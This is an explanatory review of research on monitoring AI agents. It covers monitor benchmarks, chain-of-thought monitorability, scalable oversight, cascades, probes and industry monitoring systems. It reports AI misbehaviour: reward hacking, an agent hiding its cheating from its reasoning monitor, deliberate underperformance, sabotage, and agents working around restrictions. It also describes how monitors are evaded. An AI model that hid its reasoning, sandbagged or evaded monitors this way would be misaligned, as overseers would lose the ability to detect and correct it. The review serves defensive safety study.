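The user requests in the decomposition traces come from the dataset that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published. The injection traces begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark. Gemma 4 wrote the rest, including invented tool outputs. Of the 17 monitor configurations tested, 14 were prompts for general language models and three used guard models.

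These are the main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is the highest each monitor achieved at a false-positive rate of 10% or less.

| What the monitor reads and rates | AUROC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Full history; the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
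| Full history; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes picked from the history; the agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

All nine models that ran both versions of the monitor did better on decomposition when they read the history and rated the overall intent than when they read one message. The single-message monitor still did well. Many steps in these traces are clearly suspicious on their own, unlike the steps that Kothamasu and colleagues designed, so the benchmark may understate how much a monitor needs memory.

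The monitor that rated overall intent failed on prompt injection because every injection trace contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of those harmless traces the highest score. Asking it to rate the agent's current action instead solved most of the problem, because the agent acts differently when it follows the instruction than when it ignores it. On decomposition, the change lowered AUROC by only 0.008.

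Mixing harmless requests into the decomposition traces lowered recall on Gemma 4 by only 1 to 5 percentage points. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an earlier study with 50 agent tasks, found that unrelated harmless steps made monitors much less accurate. Without those steps, the best monitor reached 86%. The newer monitors may be better at ignoring irrelevant steps, which a running total can't do. But the two studies also used different tasks, and neither shows whether the monitors or the tasks explain the different results.

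### The harm window

A monitor can have high recall and still raise its alarms at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which runs from the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful until the action that achieves the overall goal. In the phishing trace described earlier, the window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68, so a first flag on the draft at message 14 counts as early. The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition and 2 for prompt injection.

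The next table gives the share of harmful traces in which Gemma 4's first flag fell inside the window. The first column uses the threshold that worked best on the test data. The second uses a threshold chosen in advance from separate harmless traces, as an operator would have to do.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition, best threshold | Decomposition, threshold set in advance | Injection, best threshold |
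|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| Full history; the overall intent | 17% | 4% | No usable threshold |
| Full history; the agent's current action | 43% | 21% | 95% |
| Quotes picked from the history; the agent's behaviour | 50% | 38% | 90% |

The best monitor on Qwen3.6 did slightly better on decomposition, at 54% with the most favourable threshold.

Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Of the 21 examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good reason. Many operators would want to hear about a phishing email while the agent is still drafting it, so the timing scores make these monitors look worse than they are.

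The monitor that rated overall intent also lost credit on a technicality, because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's own messages, its score rose from 17% to 41%.

The start of the window is uncertain too. Claude Opus 5, a language model, chose it for the decomposition traces, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 traces that it also labelled. *PASTABench* (2026) also scores monitors on when they intervene, along with whether they do and which risk they identify.

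The refusal traces show a different kind of false alarm. Each one copies a harmful trace up to some step, then the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces on most models because of the preparation that came before.

The monitor that rated overall intent flagged about 95% of these traces on Gemma 4. On most models, it gave the refusal message an average of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, apparently because an agent that explains its refusal also describes the harmful plan. An operator might still want to know that a user made such a request, but reviewing these alarms leaves less time for cases where the agent went ahead.

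The benchmark does not test a deliberate adversary, but in one check a language model reworded parts of 40 harmful traces of each type without changing the harmful actions. At most five of the 40 got past a monitor. This was a weak test, because a real adversary could also choose different actions. In another study that the paper cites, where the agent was the adversary, the monitor always caught fewer than half of the attacks.

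### Guard models and long traces

Guard models had the same weakness as the monitor that rated overall intent, but in a milder form. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.913 on decomposition and 0.803 on prompt injection, and Qwen3Guard had 0.897 and 0.634. Giving Llama Guard a policy written for the benchmark helped slightly on decomposition but made no difference on injection. Pramod and colleagues explain that guards check for categories of harmful content, and no category covers an agent following an instruction that its user never gave.

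Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, offer a different explanation. They tested 13 general language models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 traces of tool use, covering 12 kinds of risk. The general models consistently did better than the guards. A model's score correlated strongly (0.79) with its ability to handle structured data, such as the format agents use for tool calls, and had almost no correlation with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

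The Oxford researchers looked for a similar effect by giving the guards each message separately instead of merging neighbouring ones. This changed AUROC by at most 0.019. But the tool calls stayed in the same format, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation in *TraceSafe*. Both problems could be real. Training guards on tool use might help with either, and in *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues trained one to judge tool calls before they run.

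Monitors in *TraceSafe* were no less accurate on longer traces. Their accuracy even improved in later stages, as they had more of the agent's behaviour to judge and relied less on descriptions of its tools.

However, an average can hide large differences between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on traces of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short traces were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-trace scores did not predict this. Operators therefore have to test a monitor on traces as long as the ones their agents produce.

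More history also can't help if it contains no relevant evidence. In one condition, the researchers built the traces so that no single trace contained anything that could distinguish a violation from acceptable work. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length.

### Memory across accounts

A monitor that reads an entire trace can still miss a task whose steps are split across different users' accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a stateful monitor for this case, which carries evidence from earlier activity into later judgements. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group collects enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the most relevant examples together and decides whether they belong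 to one attack.

The stateful and standard monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison isolates the effect of the added memory fairly well. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The extra review added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

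Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and harmful conversations may be much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service. False alarms are also a burden at this scale. At a rate of 1.5%, the monitor wrongly interrupts about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found that differences in wording could scatter related requests across several groups and delay the review, so the designers made the system also check nearby groups. The monitor's memory also caused false alarms, because ambiguous examples stayed in a group for too long and made later requests look suspicious. To reduce these, the designers removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples. The system still has to store and compare conversations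 from many users, which creates a privacy risk for people who have done nothing wrong.

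## How well can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Even a monitor that reads a whole trace has to interpret it correctly. Operators often choose a monitor less capable than the agent, either to save money or because they have more reason to trust an older model. A weaker monitor can work because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a monitor can recognise a command that deletes a large database even if it couldn't build one.

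Checking is much harder when the monitor has to establish that nothing is wrong. If an agent hides one flaw in 10,000 lines of code, a monitor that knows where to look may see it at once, but a monitor that doesn't know has to understand every line that could contain it.

The monitor may also lack the expertise to judge the agent's work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people often hire an agent because they lack some specialised skill, and the same lack makes the agent's work hard for them to supervise.

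A monitor that can check only a model's conclusions misses every case where the model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses physics questions at the limit of what models can do, because models make errors there without researchers having to plant them.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a related problem. Companies were training models partly on human ratings of their answers, but people might eventually be unable to rate those answers reliably. To study what would happen then, the researchers used a small model in place of the human raters. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct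 labels.

They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels, and the strong model would have scored 90% with correct labels, then the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half.

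The strong models almost always did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real safety training, the strong models usually recovered only about 10%.

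Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model can outperform its weaker teacher because it already has much of the ability it needs and only needs the teacher's labels to identify the task. When the strong model was much more capable than its teacher, though, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, also identifies the teacher's errors as a main limit and warns against training the strong model on them for too long.

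Monitoring is a different problem from training, although people sometimes cite these results as a reason to trust weak monitors. In training, the strong model's own knowledge can correct the weak model's mistakes. A monitor gives the final verdict, so the agent's knowledge won't correct the error if the monitor mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one.

The training experiments also assumed that the student had no reason to exploit its teacher's ignorance. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes later experiments in which strong models seemed to meet their weak supervisors' expectations but misbehaved in areas the supervisors could not evaluate. This happened more as the capability gap grew.

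### Reading the agent's chain of thought

A weak monitor's job is easier if the agent writes down what it is trying to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model for reward hacking during training on programming tasks. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making the tests pass without fixing the program. GPT-4o caught about 60% of the hacks when it saw only the agent's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. The agent often stated its plan outright, so GPT-4o didn't have to work it out from the code.

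The researchers then penalised the agent during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training improved the agent's behaviour. With more, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. An agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and a monitor that relies on the written reasoning can't distinguish the two.

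OpenAI therefore has a policy against scoring the chain of thought during this kind of training. In 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides what a monitor needs from a chain of thought into legibility and coverage. Legibility means that a person can follow the text, and coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its final output. A legible chain of thought can still omit some of that reasoning.

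In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some of them, researchers slip a hint into the agent's task, and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

g-mean² = recall × share of negative cases correctly cleared

A monitor's score is its accuracy on cases it should flag multiplied by its accuracy on cases it shouldn't. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that gets 90% of both kinds right scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor judged a strong agent better when the monitor spent longer reasoning, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

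Longer chains of thought were also generally easier to monitor. An operator could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, which could be equally capable and easier to monitor but would use more computing power overall.

OpenAI has since repeated these tests on new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported somewhat lower monitorability for GPT-5.4 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking, which also acted as the monitor. Much of the decline may have come from a flaw in the tests. In one test, the monitor looked for anything suspicious while the grader counted only one kind of misconduct, so the two disagreed even when the tested model's reasoning was clear.

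The decline was more serious six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, as the monitor. Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but in two sets of tests it remained even in long chains of thought.

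Astra also needs less written reasoning than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that takes people 30.9 minutes, without writing anything down. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. OpenAI told models to follow rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not train Astra directly on its chain of thought to any significant extent, and is still investigating the cause.

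Access to the agent's actions made up for much of this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors that read only the chain of thought often missed it, but a sensitive monitor that also read the actions caught nearly every case. The harmful actions were usually obvious, which made them easier to catch. The system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable at giving such cases the highest priority.

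Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. OpenAI told models to do badly on a multiple-choice test and to hide it. A monitor designed to look for this in the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which also read the models' actions, caught almost none from either model. Sol's reasoning contained the evidence, but the general monitor rarely flagged it.

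*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. The chain of thought can reveal an agent's plan, but it can also contain a convincing excuse, which is why auto mode's monitor does not see the agent's prose. Operators have to test which effect is stronger for their own monitor.

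### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as models improve. They treat it as a game that either the overseer or the overseen model wins. Each language model receives two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for its skill as overseer and one for its skill at defeating oversight. If the overseer's rating is G and the other model's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

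p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the overseer is rated 1,000 and its opponent 1,100. Then 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, and the overseer wins 1/2.78 of the time, or 36%. If the opponent's rating rises to 1,400, the overseer's chance falls to 1/11, or 9%.

These are ratings for one particular game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off once extra ability brings no further advantage:

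| General ability g | Skill at the game |
|---|---|
| Below g₁ | E₁ |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | E₁ + α(g − g₁) |
| Above g₂ | E₂ |

The slope α measures how much skill at the game rises with general ability. If α is 0.5 for overseers, an overseer that is 400 points less capable is only 200 points worse at the game. If the two sides would otherwise be evenly matched, it then wins 24% of the time, rather than the 9% it would win if α were 1.

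The researchers measured both skills in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the overseer checks a program for hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
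|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Flat | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks next to the others.

The estimates in the last column allow the overseer to work through intermediate models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Suppose that each side's skill rises one point for every point of general ability, and that the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, a single check succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and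 both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model reduces this to 56%, because three checks must then succeed.

Intermediate models make oversight worse when the game favours the overseen model by enough. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but if the first check passes a dishonest model, the next check depends on that model's honesty.

The estimates at a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the most capable models succeeded little more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

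The steep line in Backdoor Code is also less alarming than it looks. More capable models more often wrote malicious code that worked, but that code was no harder to detect than working code from weaker models. Engels and colleagues point out that the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people. The study used early-2025 models that were asked to play a role, so its main value is its method, which researchers could apply to newer models and more realistic tasks.

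### Helping a weak monitor

Researchers disagree about how much a weak monitor can improve without using a more capable model. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that improving how the monitor reads a trace let weaker models oversee stronger agents.

*No One Monitor Fits All* compares five ways of using a monitor, including questioning and debate, across five models and two types of task. GPT-5 did well when it simply judged the trace. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate about the trace without seeing the trace. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less, whichever method it used. The study concludes that current strategies do not significantly help weak monitors.

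Both results could be right, because the studies tested different kinds of help. Arranging a long trace so the monitor can handle it in parts simplifies the monitor's task. A debate gives it a new task, judging which side argues better, and GPT-4o-mini may not be good at that either. With only five models, the study also can't show exactly how capable a monitor must be for such methods to work.

Other tools can also help weak monitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave six of them hints from formal analysis, software that works out properties of a trace by fixed rules, as they watched a much stronger agent. Across the six monitors, the hints significantly improved both AUROC and recall at a 5% false-positive rate, with little extra computation. Combining several monitors can help too. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, combining three different monitors built on one small model improved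 performance 2.4 times as much as combining three identical ones.

A weaker model can also be trained as a monitor. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black Box Scheming* describes a 27-billion-parameter open model trained to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its users did not give it. The monitor read only the agent's actions. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that received only instructions, and it cost less to run. The most capable commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, outperformed it without special training but cost more.

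### The size of the gap and the monitor's own skill

If a monitor's performance depends on how much weaker it is than the agent, a monitor that works today will get worse as agents improve, and operators will have to keep replacing it. But if it only needs enough skill to recognise a particular kind of harm, it may remain useful for years.

In Engels and colleagues' formula, the chance of winning a game depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings. But those ratings level off as general ability rises, so a gap in general ability may make no difference once both sides have mastered the game. Recognising a card number in plain text is an extreme case, because a monitor that can already do this reliably will still do so when a more capable agent writes the number.

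*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from agents. Its monitors could ask an agent questions while it worked but could not block anything. The researchers gave five agents ordinary office tasks and a harmful side task, and told them to expect questions. With a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.7, agents completed the side task in 20.7% of runs, versus 46.0% without questions.

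Weaker monitors also helped. Monitors that scored below the agent on a general measure of capability reduced completion by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for those that scored above it. Shan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the capability gap caused the difference, because monitors that scored below the agent were also likely to be less capable in absolute terms. The study also measured how questions changed the agents' behaviour, not how accurately the monitors judged it.

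Other results depend less on the gap between the two models. In *No One Monitor Fits All*, how much each strategy helped depended on the monitor's own ability. The simple classifier in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* beat far more capable models at the one task it had learned.

The capability gap seems to matter most when the agent controls what evidence the monitor receives. Sol had access to the chain of thought in both cases, but Astra's was less informative because it included less of the model's reasoning. Improving Sol's reading ability would not have supplied the missing text. To settle the question, researchers could test one monitor on increasingly capable agents, then test one agent with several different monitors, using the same harmful actions throughout.

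### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring its own staff's coding agents with its most capable models, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, rather than with a weak monitor. The monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and did not yet cover the rest, which came mainly from custom or local setups.

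The monitor found agents working around restrictions, such as by calling other copies of themselves, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to finish their tasks, and reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. But the September tests showed that a general monitor can miss nearly all deliberate underperformance, so OpenAI's report is weak evidence that there was none.

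Using the strongest model as the monitor closes the gap in ability, but a model that checks its own copies may share their blind spots. If it had goals of its own, it might also choose not to report the copies' misbehaviour. The OpenAI team accepted these risks for now because the misbehaviour it had seen came mostly from eagerness to complete a task. It also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same traces.

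As evidence for its system, OpenAI noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It also criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how many of those flags reach a person, since later filters can discard them.

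The whole monitoring process could catch far fewer attacks than the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes on 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 75% of the attacks they receive. The process then catches 54% of attacks. GovAI recommends that companies publish figures for each of these stages, along with the share of traffic they monitor and the time between an attack and its detection.

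The Astra system card gives some idea of how many alerts such a monitor produces. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, with software simulating the tools. The monitor rated each result from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and 4 means an action that is part of a broader harmful plan.

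| Monitor's rating | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| 3 | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| 4 | None | None |

People could easily review Astra's 34 serious flags, but the less serious ones covered about 7,400 tasks. These are the monitor's own ratings, so they don't measure how many harmful actions it missed. Part of Astra's apparent improvement over Sol could come from Astra being harder to monitor. OpenAI's other tests of Astra's behaviour suggest the improvement is real, but in 9.6% of the simulated tasks Astra mentioned that it might be being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

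When OpenAI released Astra, it extended a similar system to outside customers who use the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, though sometimes too late to prevent harm. Some software sends requests to Astra without an identifier that links them. The monitor still checks each request, but it can't combine them into a full trace or automatically pause the conversation.

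## How far do staged checks and readings of a model's internals help?

Running a capable monitor on everything an agent does is expensive. Operators can avoid most of that cost with a cascade, a series of checks in which a cheap one decides what a more expensive one examines. They can tolerate many false alarms from the cheap check, because each flag only triggers the more expensive check.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

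Suppose again that a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day and that 100 of these are leaks. Stage one flags 90 of the leaks and 49,995 (5%) of the 999,900 harmless actions, so stage two examines 50,085 actions. If stage two recognises 90% of the leaks it receives, the cascade catches 81 of the 100.

If stage one costs 1 unit per action and stage two costs 100, the total is

1,000,000 × 1 + 50,085 × 100 ≈ 6 million units

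Running stage two on every action would use 100 million units and, with the same recall, catch 90 leaks. By running it only on the actions stage one flags, the operator misses nine more leaks but uses 94% fewer units. Stage two also removes most of stage one's false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions it receives, reviewers get about 500 false alarms a day instead of 49,995.

However, stage two never examines what stage one lets through. Suppose the leaks now come in a disguised form, and stage one's recall on them falls to 0.10:

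| | Stage one's recall is 0.90 | Stage one's recall is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks that reach stage two | 90 | 10 |
| Leaks caught | 81 | 9 |
| Leaks caught by a perfect stage two | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms for reviewers | 500 | 500 |
| Total cost | 6.0 million | 6.0 million |

The operator might not notice the change, because costs and false alarms stay the same and a drop in confirmed leaks could look like better behaviour.

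The operator can check whether stage one's recall has fallen by also sending stage two a random sample of the actions that stage one cleared. A 1% sample adds about 9,500 actions a day and raises the total cost by about 16%. It offers little direct protection because it catches less than one extra leak a day. But over 30 days it would find about 24 leaks if stage one's recall had fallen to 0.10, compared with about three if recall were still 0.90. The sample can reveal only leaks that stage two can recognise.

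Another option is to run two cheap checks side by side and pass on whatever either one flags. If each misses 10 of the 100 leaks and their misses are independent, both will miss only about one. If they miss the same 10, the second check adds running costs and false alarms but catches no more leaks. A second check therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. Two name taggers, for example, would both miss a customer whom an agent describes without naming.

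### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode checks actions in stages. Fixed rules first let through tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026.

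The model first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If its answer is to block, it receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

Neither stage receives the agent's prose or the tools' outputs, either of which could sway the verdict. The engineers also tried withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly asked for.

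When an agent hands part of its job to a second agent, its instruction looks to the second agent's monitor like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent issues it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first.

Anthropic measured each stage's errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
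|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, usually because it mistook something the user had said for consent. Most of the misses on overeager actions came from the reasoning stage, unlike in the invented example. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

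In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of auto mode with human approvers, paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked about 89% throughout. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect. But real users approve 97% of requests, so inattention is probably common outside the study too.

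Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, though outsiders ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research supplied attacks that helped Anthropic improve the monitor, then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Monitors do much worse against an agent that is trying to defeat them. *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, October 2026) reported that production monitors, including auto mode, failed to block over 55% of an adversarial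 agent's attacks.

### How an activation probe works

A cascade's first stage has to be cheap to run, but a cheap monitor is usually less capable than the agent. An activation probe is meant to avoid this trade-off by reusing computation the agent's model has already done.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. These numbers depend on the token and on the text before it. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

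z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. For example, if there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, then z is 2 and the probability of harm is 88%.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels. The model does not change. It already computes the activations when it processes new text, so the only extra work is computing the probe's weighted sum.

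*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

A probe that runs while the model is writing has to score every token, but the training labels describe whole conversations. If a harmful conversation starts with an innocent greeting, ordinary training pushes the probe to treat the greeting as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t a weight in training that depends on its current score:

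weight of position t = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

The sum covers all positions s in the conversation. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%, so training puts almost all the weight on the passage that looks harmful and very little on the opening. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises the probe for any passage it wrongly scores as harmful. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

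### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". An earlier version checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so it missed answers whose meaning was clear only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a monitor that reads the whole exchange, then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needs.

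Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
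| One model reads the exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost of the third system shows why the first stage matters so much. Its small model cost a third as much per exchange as the larger one, but it read everything, while the larger one read about 10%. Taking the larger model's cost as 1, the total was 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43, and the small model accounted for 77% of it. (Newer models and better engineering also contributed to the saving over the second system.)

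In the final system, a probe that uses almost no compute checks all traffic and passes on 5.5% of it, which lowers the total to about 0.055. This simple calculation gives an eightfold saving, the same as Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe also improves the final decision. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the language model's, weighted 0.45. Of about 7,000 recorded attacks, the combination let through far fewer than either did alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's than two language models' scores were with each other, so each could catch some attacks the other missed. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did.

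The savings in compute are well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight questions. But they found only one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that this system is harder to defeat than the others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

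### Google's probes for Gemini

When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with language models, they cut the recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens. Agents that read whole code repositories can produce much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that this difference in length could make a probe useless.

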